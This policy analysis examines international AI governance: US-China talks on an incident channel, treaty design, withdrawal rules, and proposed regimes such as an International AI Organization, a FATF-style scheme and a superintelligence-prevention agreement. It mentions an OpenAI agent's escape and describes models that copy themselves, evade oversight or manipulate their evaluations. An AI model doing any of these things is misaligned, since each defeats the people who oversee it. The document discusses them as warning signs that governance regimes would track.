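The United States and China are the two countries whose absence would most damage an AI treaty. They held a first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping and Donald Trump agreed, during Xi's state visit to Washington days later, to hold another round of the AI dialogue in November and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House announced that the two leaders would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but Xinhua's account of the outcomes calls it artificial intelligence.

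CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups from the summit. The incident channel is the most concrete result, but the governments have not settled most of its details. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) points out that the White House never defined an incident. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) adds that nobody knows what notice each side would owe the other. In mid-November it was still unclear who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

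It is unclear from the terms published so far whether Washington would have to warn Beijing about another escape like that of OpenAI's agent. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, calls for the two sides to agree on what counts as a major risk, which incidents they must report and how quickly, and what happens to a side that fails to report. It also quotes California state senator Jerry McNerney, who thinks his state could build trust with China while the federal government moves slowly.

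Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, sounded more ambitious on 10 November. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Regulators need this kind of exchange before they can recognise each other's tests, so it may matter more than the hotline.

On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened its chip rules, and a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about an AI supply-chain agreement that the United States had signed with nine countries. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, objected to closed and exclusive circles in AI, according to *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (曾, 2026).

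Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes their approaches as contrasting. News agencies disagree about Trump's exact words to the summit. In IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), he opposes "any form of robust regulation", while in Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), he opposes "globalist" regulation. A president who objects only to globalist regulation might still accept an American law that happened to match other countries' laws, but one who objects to any robust regulation would not. The "globalist" wording fits better with a September warning from Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, whom Stan quotes as saying that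 dialogue must not drift towards global governance.

After Trump and Xi met, Bessent said they had agreed on a human role in military decisions and that no major operation should begin without a person involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the Chinese account, reproduced in Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi asks that AI always remain under human control, but there is no mention of such an agreement. Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government has explained how the pledge would work. The pledge resembles a November 2024 statement in which Xi and Joe Biden agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

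None of this obliges a developer in either country to do anything. The governments have published no common standard, inspection rights, deadline for alerts or penalties. Their dispute over chips continues, and their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

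On 24 November, Gilad Abiri's Caixin article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round of the US-China AI dialogue as due that month. It proposes that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. If they did, they would be working on a shared minimum standard for the first time.

### A club, a pair or everyone?

Negotiators could begin with a few like-minded countries, with the United States and China, or with every state at once.

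| Starting group | Main attraction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A small club, such as the EU, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea | Working regulators and similar laws | Leaves out most frontier developers |
| The United States and China | Covers nearly all frontier developers | Deep distrust, and no say for anyone else |
| All states, through the UN | Legitimacy, and few places left to form a haven | Slow, and likely to settle on weak rules |

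The case for a club comes partly from climate policy. In *Climate Clubs* (2015) the economist William Nordhaus modelled a group of countries that cut emissions and put a small tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff held a large group together in his model, and without one no stable coalition cut emissions by much. A tariff is also easier to carry out than a total ban. But a club without the United States would be in the same position as the treaty in the ten-state example, with one large state outside. It could still agree on tests, share inspectors and recognise members' certificates, which would save work if the United States later decided to join.

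A US–China core seems to offer much better coverage. According to UN figures cited in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026), American and Chinese companies operate more than 90 percent of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work. If both governments made those companies refuse uncertified models, developers of such models would have few places left to rent compute. The two governments would still need help from Taiwan and the Netherlands to control the supply of new chips. A pact between two rivals is also fragile, because it would end if either left.

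Camelli and de Mooij, of New York University's Center on International Cooperation, favor working through the UN. They argue that clubs write rules to suit the few countries that build AI, and they count 118 countries outside every existing international initiative on governing it. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in July 2026, in Geneva. Finlay and Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, report in *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026) that 170 countries attended. But the Dialogue meets for only two days a year, negotiates nothing binding, and had no new money from the UN's regular budget. Camelli and de Mooij hope it will produce a roadmap whose annexes include minimum documentation for AI systems and templates for mutual recognition. Even the Dialogue's supporters don't expect all 170 countries to do everything together, and Finlay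 and Bogantes Zamora suggest that a small group of countries try shared regulatory trials first.

The ozone treaty began with about two dozen signatories that used most of the world's CFCs, and any other country could join later. An AI treaty could copy that by taking effect only once its members hosted, say, two-thirds of frontier compute. That would be a better test than counting ratifications, as the Council of Europe convention does, because five countries with no frontier developer could meet that convention's threshold. A two-thirds rule would almost certainly give the United States a veto, but it may have one in practice anyway. If the United States refuses to join for years, a club is the best fallback, mainly because it would keep the methods and the inspectors in use.

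### What would other countries want in return?

Most governments have no frontier developer to regulate, so an AI treaty would place little burden on them. It would also offer them little beyond protection from disasters, which they would get without joining. Camelli and de Mooij cite UN figures showing that more than 150 countries have no AI computing hub. Their roadmap proposes to address this with shared access to compute, datasets in more languages and a voluntary trust fund or credit scheme. Finlay and Bogantes Zamora want a dedicated fund, like the one that supports the UN's climate science panel, to pay for poorer countries' officials and researchers to attend the talks.

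Earlier treaties have also offered states benefits for joining. The Non-Proliferation Treaty promises help with peaceful nuclear technology to states that give up nuclear weapons. Under the Montreal Protocol's ozone fund, engineers could work out how much to pay because converting a foam factory has a known cost. Payments for joining an AI treaty would be harder to set, because nobody can estimate the value of the AI industry that Kenya or Indonesia might have had otherwise.

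An AI fund the size of the ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund could buy little hardware. The Multilateral Fund's budget for 2024 to 2026 is $965 million, or about $322 million a year. At $30,000 a chip, that would buy about 10,700 chips a year, or about 70 for each of 150 countries, with nothing left for buildings or electricity. The same sum would pay for a lot of inspectors, training and subsidised access to existing models, which are probably better uses of the money.

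Giving away access is also safer than giving away chips or weights, because the supplier can withdraw it if a government stops enforcing the standard. Recipients may dislike it for that reason. Washington's June order to Anthropic showed other governments how quickly they could lose access. A treaty could promise that members in good standing would keep their access and that no single government could cut it off. Many countries might value this promise more than a grant, although Washington would be reluctant to agree to it.

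No fund could compensate the United States or China for holding back an industry they regard as vital to their security. Each would join only if it thought the risks were real and the other would comply. Persuading smaller states to join costs less now than it will later, because as training costs fall, more of them will have something to lose by joining.

### Leaving the treaty

Member states can also leave. In the ten-state example, the full treaty survives one departure because the remaining nine get 11 each and would get only 9 outside. After a second departure, the remaining eight get 9 each and would lose nothing by leaving. After a third, the remaining seven get 7 each, and every one of them would do better by leaving. If a large economy leaves first, the collapse can start immediately.

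The historical record is mixed on whether one country's exit from a treaty leads others to leave. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleships, one country's notice of termination ended the treaty for all. Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty lapsed two years later. The United States has left the Paris climate agreement twice, and Finke records no other country that followed it out. But Paris has no trade ban and requires members only to set their own targets, so staying in takes little effort. Many members also ignore its requirements without leaving. New national plans were due in February 2025, and by September only 57 of 194 members had submitted one.

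Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, states normally can't withdraw from a treaty that has no exit clause, unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. Most governments insist on an exit clause. In arms control treaties, the clause usually lets a state withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. The United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. North Korea used one to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, but many members still don't accept that its withdrawal was valid.

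Finke surveyed eight agreements, covering nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and ozone. None named a condition under which the whole treaty would end because it had achieved its purpose. Such a condition would help the agreement Finke has in mind, a cap on the compute that developers may use to train a model, because governments would accept a cap more readily if they knew what would lift it. He assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed and that some weaker states have not.

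Finke then compares seven possible conditions for relaxing the cap. A fixed date is easy to verify and has good precedents, but developers would spend the last months preparing to race. A period without AI accidents would also be easy to check, but someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an accident, and safety under a cap is weak evidence of safety without one. He considers real progress in preparedness, such as better control of AI systems, the most accurate condition, but experts don't agree on how to measure it.

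Finke therefore recommends postponing the decision. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and damage to society, which the members would have to approve. If they couldn't agree in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A state could withdraw because of extraordinary events with four months' notice, but Finke would remove even that right if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

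The four-month notice period is based on construction times. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so members would have time to respond if an outsider started one. The notice period would do less to contain a departing member that already had the chips. A state with 100,000 chips could finish a training run at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP three days after its obligations ended.

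A permanent safety standard would need rules for states that withdraw. Members could agree in advance that a state's certificates lapse on the day it gives notice, and that chips it bought under treaty licences stay open to inspection after it leaves. If its government refused the inspectors, the remaining members could do little about the chips it already had except stop selling it more. But without certificates, its developers would lose foreign sales from the first day, a heavier penalty than parties to the Paris Agreement face for withdrawing.

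## Comparing the proposed AI regimes

Several authors have designed whole regimes for AI that combine the tools of the older treaties. No state has adopted any of them, so there are no results to compare. Readers can still work out what each regime would do in a particular case, and the regimes differ most when a state has never joined.

### The International AI Organization

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) to run their system of jurisdictional certification. Members would bar AI products from uncertified states and could also stop exporting chips and other AI inputs to them. The import ban reduces what a developer can earn from a model, while the export ban makes the model harder to build.

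Because certification would require states to have enforcement laws after some lead time, a state couldn't leave enforcement to others without risking its own certification. Suppose, for illustration, that a state earns 100 a year from AI trade with certified states and 5 from trade with an uncertified one. Without the requirement, it would gain 5 by ignoring the ban on uncertified trade, but with the requirement it would also risk losing the 100. Enforcement would therefore be the default, and states would have to coordinate to avoid it.

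The calculation depends on whether the IAIO would really withdraw a certificate. If the state puts the chance of losing its certificate below 5 percent, it still gains by ignoring the ban. A small state would probably take the threat seriously, but the United States might not.

Any threshold written into such a regime in 2023, when the proposal appeared, would look dated by now. For example, the regime might have limited training runs to 10²⁴ operations and data centres to 1,000 chips. These limits are consistent with each other, since 1,000 Nvidia H100s perform 10²⁴ operations in about 29 days. The largest training runs have since exceeded the first limit more than 100-fold, and Anthropic's project with Amazon exceeds the second about 1,000-fold.

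### A scheme modelled on finance, and a pact on warning signs

Shlomit Wagman once chaired the risk group of the anti-money-laundering body FATF and ran Israel's authority in the same field. In *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, Wagman (2026) argues that nuclear arms control is the wrong comparison for AI. Nuclear weapons were state programmes with identifiable facilities, whereas private companies build AI on commercial infrastructure that is already spread around the world. In these respects, AI is more like banking. Shankar also recommends FATF as a model for AI in *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model for the G7*.

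Under Wagman's scheme, governments would first agree on broad norms for risks that already worry everyone, then turn these into criteria about real-world outcomes. Panels of public- and private-sector experts would judge whether companies and states meet the criteria. Those that do would get market access and cooperation, and those that don't would face rising costs. She considers an understanding between the United States and China essential, but would rely on a wider coalition such as the G20 to maintain pressure. The IAIO would judge only states, so a good developer in a badly run country could do better under her scheme.

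Wagman's second proposal, in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026), requires less agreement. She doubts that the two countries will soon agree on privacy, censorship or military use, but neither gains from losing control of a system that can copy itself, evade oversight or help someone cause a biological catastrophe. She proposes that they agree in advance on warning signs, such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, or increasingly sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their evaluations. When the signs show that a dangerous capability is approaching faster than the safeguards, developers would slow or pause specified steps before reaching that capability.

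*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a related treaty, in which the findings of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models, could trigger a pause. That treaty relies on an institute's judgement about a model, whereas Wagman's pact would rest more on indicators agreed in advance. This leaves less to argue about when the time comes to decide, but makes the wording very important.

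One of Wagman's indicators is an unusual increase in compute, but developers increase their compute every year. Suppose the pact defines an unusual increase as a tripling within a year. A developer that multiplies its compute by 2.9 each year would never trigger the brake, and after three years it would have about 24 times as much as it started with. The pact would also need a ceiling on total compute, which would bring back the arguments about thresholds that she hoped to avoid.

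### When is it rational to hold back?

Both of Wagman's schemes assume that a government might prefer restraint to winning. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for the United States and for China. A small game shows what must be true for mutual restraint to be rational. Each cell gives an invented score for the state choosing the row.

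| | The other state holds back | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 2 or 4 | 1 |

The score for racing alone is the crux. If it is 4, a state does better by racing whatever the other does, and both end up with 1. If it is 2, because the winner may lose control of what it has built, a state does best by matching its rival. Let p be the chance that the rival is holding back. Holding back is then worth 3p on average, and racing is worth

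2p + (1 − p) = p + 1

so a state should hold back when p is above one half. Inspections help by raising p. But if racing alone scores 4, racing is worth 3p + 1, which always beats 3p, and no amount of inspection changes the answer.

A speaker in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, gives a reason for choosing the lower score. Nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage, but a misaligned superintelligence, one with goals that conflict with people's, would kill its owner too. Many officials in Washington and Beijing seem to believe that falling behind is the greater danger. Persuading them otherwise is separate from verification and probably has to come first.

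Martin and Kelly (2026) address verification in a companion article, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*. They hold that states can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and independently audit. That seems plausible for a developer whose government lets auditors in, since they could start with the records that data centres and cloud companies already keep. It seems less plausible where the government keeps auditors out.

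### An agreement to stop superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the strictest proposal. It is meant to stop anyone from building AI that is substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task until this can be done safely, which the researchers think could take decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition through an Executive Council, which other powerful states could join.

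Under the proposed agreement, a coalition of countries would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The coalition would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or undermines verification, because better algorithms could otherwise make up for the limit on compute. People could still use today's AI.

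No one could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. This limit fits the thresholds of 10²² operations for monitoring and 10²⁴ for the ban. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second per chip, someone hiding 16 chips could reach the monitoring threshold in about 18 days but would need about five years to reach the ban. Sixteen chips cost about $500,000, so the rule would also apply to many university laboratories and small companies.

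Inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips. The closest precedent for the scale is the nuclear inspectorate, the IAEA, which carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, or a little over two per facility, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) at Uppsala University. If the world's 20 million or so frontier AI chips sat in sites averaging 10,000 chips, there would be about 2,000 sites. That number is manageable, but keeping an inspector at a site all the time costs far more than sending one twice a year.

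Scher and colleagues insist that an agreement cover every country because they expect those outside it to catch up. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months if only the United States paused, and that someone else would in perhaps a couple of years if China paused too. So they would have the coalition offer outsiders security and access to AI infrastructure, and impose sanctions where that fails. As a last resort, the coalition would disrupt an outsider's AI project.

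In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a milder version of the same structure. An International AI Agency would harmonise and monitor national rules, and a "Secure Chips Agreement" would limit the spread of advanced chips, building on existing export controls.

| Proposal | Standard | Who checks | Consequence of failing | Treatment of outsiders |
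|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAIO (Trager and colleagues) | Minimum rules for national regulators | The IAIO checks states; regulators check companies | Loss of certificate and of AI trade | Same trade bans as for failed members |
| FATF-style scheme (Wagman) | Outcomes, based on shared norms | Mixed public and private expert panels | Escalating costs, less market access | Pressure from a broad coalition such as the G20 |
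| Warning-sign pact (Wagman) | Agreed indicators of approaching danger | Possibly evaluators inside companies, plus checks between rivals | Developers slow or pause specified steps | Starts with the United States and China |
| Agency and chip agreement (Belfield) | Harmonised national rules based on compute | International AI Agency | Controls on advanced chips | A non-proliferation regime for chips |
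| Superintelligence agreement (Scher and colleagues) | No training above 10²⁴ operations; limits on research | Inspectors at monitored sites, intelligence agencies | Sanctions, visa bans, disruption | Incentives first, then the same coercion |

### A developer with no foreign customers

Suppose that a state outside every AI agreement hosts a data centre with 20,000 H100-equivalents. The chips cost about $600 million and draw about 20 megawatts. A local developer uses them to train a frontier model, which it then runs only inside its own group of companies. It sells nothing abroad. These are the times it would need to pass some of the thresholds in current law and in the proposals:

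| Operations | Where the threshold comes from | Time on 20,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Monitoring under the superintelligence agreement | 21 minutes |
| 10²⁴ | Ban under the same agreement | 35 hours |
| 10²⁵ | Most demanding tier of the EU AI Act | 2 weeks |
| 10²⁶ | California's frontier law | Just under 5 months |

A satellite search would probably spot the twenty-megawatt building, though Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a hidden site of this size. Chip makers would see the orders if the developer bought openly. Foreign governments would find it much harder to learn what the chips are doing, and would depend on spies, whistleblowers and job advertisements that reveal too much.

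The IAIO would help mainly before the developer got its chips. If the certified states that make chips refused to export them to uncertified states, the developer could not lawfully buy 20,000. Belfield's chip agreement has the same strength. But smugglers have probably taken several hundred thousand chips into China, so a determined government could likely get 20,000. Once the chips are running, the export ban can stop only replacements and upgrades, and the developer needs less than five months to finish a very large training run. The IAIO's only other measures are withdrawing certificates and banning imports, but this state never had a certificate and there would be no imports to block.

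If a panel under Wagman's first scheme followed FATF's model, it could judge the host without its consent, as FATF does with North Korea, which is on its black list. FATF usually allows a year or more before a public listing, and in that time the developer could train two models using 10²⁶ operations each. Whether a listing would work against this host depends on what "market access" covers, which Wagman doesn't specify. If it covers only the market for AI, the host would lose nothing. If a listing also makes foreign banks wary of the host's sugar exporters, those exporters may lobby the government.

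Her warning-sign pact between the United States and China has a different gap, because it would not bind the host. If the two countries slowed their own developers in the meantime, the host's developer would catch up a little. Together they could still put a lot of pressure on a small state that needs loans, fuel or military protection from one of them. That pressure may be more effective than any clause in the pact, and it could work within weeks if both governments cared enough.

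Audits like those that Martin and Kelly have in mind would stop at the data centre's door unless the host let the auditors in.

Only the superintelligence agreement has a further step. The site has 1,250 times the permitted number of unmonitored chips, so the coalition could act without knowing what the developer was training. It would still have to act before the training run began, because the run would break the ban on its second day. If the host matched the fastest construction so far, the coalition would have about four months to find the site, argue with the host, impose sanctions and see whether they worked. Sanctions rarely work that quickly, so the agreement's leaders would then be left with sabotage or force.

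### What the law would allow

In September 2026, after leaders of AI companies had publicly warned about the technology, Koh and Walton (2026) argued in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* that urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI were needed in response. For the 20,000-chip case, existing law offers a few options, most of them weak.

Unless it has promised otherwise in a trade agreement, any state may take unfriendly but lawful steps such as refusing visas, ending aid or declining to sell chips. It can do so without a finding that the host broke a rule. Countermeasures are stronger: they let an injured state suspend an obligation it owes the host, for example under a commercial treaty. But they are lawful only in response to a breach, and a host that never joined the AI treaty hasn't breached it.

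An injured state might instead rely on customary law, which binds states without a treaty. It requires a state to take reasonable care to prevent activities on its territory from causing significant harm to other states. The International Court of Justice applied this duty to a paper mill on the Uruguay River in 2010. Nobody has tested it on an AI training run, and a court might struggle to decide how much care is reasonable when experts can't measure the danger.

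The UN Security Council can bind every state, including those outside a treaty. In 2004 it used that power in Resolution 1540, which requires all states to prevent terrorists and other private groups from acquiring weapons of mass destruction. A similar resolution could extend AI chip rules to states that have not joined the treaty. It would need the agreement, or at least the abstention, of all five permanent members, so the United States and China could each block it.

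Force is lawful only in self-defence or with the UN Security Council's authorisation. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, saying it had to stop Iraq from building nuclear weapons, the Council unanimously condemned the attack. A strike on a data centre that had harmed nobody would be at least as hard to justify. Enforcing the most forceful part of the superintelligence agreement against a state that never signed would therefore probably be unlawful unless the Council approved it first.

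### The same developer with foreign customers

Suppose the developer earns $500 million a year in profit from banks and software companies in member states, and meeting the standard would cost it $100 million a year. It has no moving costs in the relocation test because it is already in the lax state. It does better by complying if it expects that it would otherwise lose more than a fifth of that profit.

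If a developer sold a model without a safety certificate, its customers would find out first. A bank's lawyers would ask for the certificate before signing a contract, and a regulator could fine the bank for using an uncertified model. Detecting the violation would not require satellite surveillance. Member states could lawfully act on their own territory within days, though a complaint under trade law might follow.

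The American order to Anthropic in June 2026 shows how quickly a company may react, and also the problems with having no procedure. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, points out that the United States has no standard process for evaluating the security risks of frontier models and no proportionate remedies when it finds a problem. Treaty members could agree beforehand on milder steps, starting with a ban on new customers.

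The developer's quickest route back depends on the scheme. Under the IAIO, it can't earn its own certificate, however careful it is. Its government has to build a competent regulator, which could take longer than the two years Mexico took to fix its aviation authority. The government could save time by asking the IAIO to monitor the developer directly. Under Wagman's scheme, a panel could assess the developer separately. That would be faster and fairer, but the developer would have less reason to press its government to regulate everyone else better.

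Foreign sales matter less under the superintelligence agreement. The developer could not get a certificate to train above 10²⁴ operations, so it would have to stop or scale down regardless of who its customers were. But the coalition could now do serious damage with ordinary sanctions and would be much less likely to consider force.

If members do shut the developer out, it can keep the model for internal use, as in the previous case, but it would be much poorer. If the chips last five years, replacing them costs about $120 million a year, excluding electricity and staff. Without the $500 million from abroad, the developer would need a profitable use for the model at home or a government willing to pay.

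### Who writes the rules?

When the companies leading a race call for everyone to slow down, rivals suspect them of wanting to protect their lead. Wagman calls this a fair question but argues that events have made the suspicion harder to maintain. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic with a warning about the race towards self-improving AI. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for slower development.

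This is decent evidence that people inside the companies are worried, but weak evidence that the rules they help to write will be fair to competitors, since a sincere person can still favour a test that their own company happens to pass. Wagman's expert panels would include private-sector members, and few people outside the frontier companies know enough about frontier models to serve. Trager and colleagues would put civil society, technical experts and states without frontier developers on the IAIO's board. That should help more with the written standard than with each national regulator's dealings with its own leading company.

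The superintelligence agreement could entrench incumbents in another way. It would let people keep using today's AI but ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Companies that already had models above the limit could presumably keep selling them, while no newcomer could train a rival. Scher and colleagues expect the agreement to impose costs on industry and financial markets, but those costs might fall unevenly.

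### Sovereignty

The IAIO would address worries about sovereignty by leaving governments to regulate their own companies. Trager and colleagues also want voting rules that respect states with and without frontier developers and make it harder to use the organisation for political ends. A state could still have to choose between changing its laws and losing its AI trade. Small exporting states have long faced the same choice in aviation and banking, and most have changed their laws.

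Scher and colleagues say more bluntly that power over the agreement reflects geopolitical realities. They would let a small number of parties change it so that it can respond quickly. Other states would get a safer world and access to AI for permitted uses. Kenya or Brazil might object that the two countries most responsible for the danger would decide what everyone else may do about it. Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement creates some pathways to authoritarian abuse, but they think the present course creates more.

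### Rules that go out of date

The proposals handle slow updating in three ways. Wagman would write criteria about outcomes, because she expects rules about technical processes to be obsolete within months. She also points out that FATF changed behaviour without a decades-long ratification process. Trager and colleagues would separate the organisation from its standards, with states agreeing on the structure within six months of a summit and developing the standards in parallel. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, sets out a similar superintelligence treaty. It calls its thresholds best guesses and suggests that such numbers might not belong in the treaty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty left the details of inspections to agreements between each country and the IAEA.

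Moving the numbers out of the treaty is the easiest of these ideas to adopt, and there seems to be no good argument against it. Outcome criteria are riskier. They go out of date slowly, but FATF assessors have found outcomes much harder to judge than laws, and a panel can't wait for an outcome that could be a catastrophe.

A fixed threshold also gets weaker each year as training becomes more efficient. If researchers cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, which is a plausible assumption, then after three years a run of 10²⁴ operations could achieve what now takes 2.7 × 10²⁵. The superintelligence agreement would try to slow these gains by restricting research. If that failed, its council would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would subject more existing data centres to approval or a ban.

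### Escalation

A coalition that promises to disrupt forbidden projects may end up at war over one. Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10 percent, and governments take strict precautions against dangers hundreds of times less likely. They would also have the coalition use diplomatic and economic pressure before anything more forceful. This will persuade readers who accept the 10 percent estimate, but those who think the true figure is a thousandth of that will see a plan to risk war over a remote danger.

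False accusations are a more immediate worry. Suppose two of the 100 large data centres outside the agreement are training forbidden models. If intelligence agencies correctly identify 90 percent of violators and wrongly accuse 5 percent of the others, they would accuse about seven sites on average, of which about five would be innocent. Trade sanctions imposed by mistake would be unpleasant but reversible. The same error rate would be intolerable for an attack, so the coalition would need to get inspectors inside a site before attacking it. A host that refused them would look guilty even if it was innocent.

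A state has little reason to defend a superintelligence project that it believes might kill its own people, so this belief is supposed to reduce the risk of conflict. But the leaders most likely to host such a project are those who don't believe this. They would see the coalition's demand as two great powers threatening to wreck a $600 million investment to keep their own lead. An offer of access to permitted AI might still persuade them, and it would be much less risky than a confrontation that tested whether the threat was serious.
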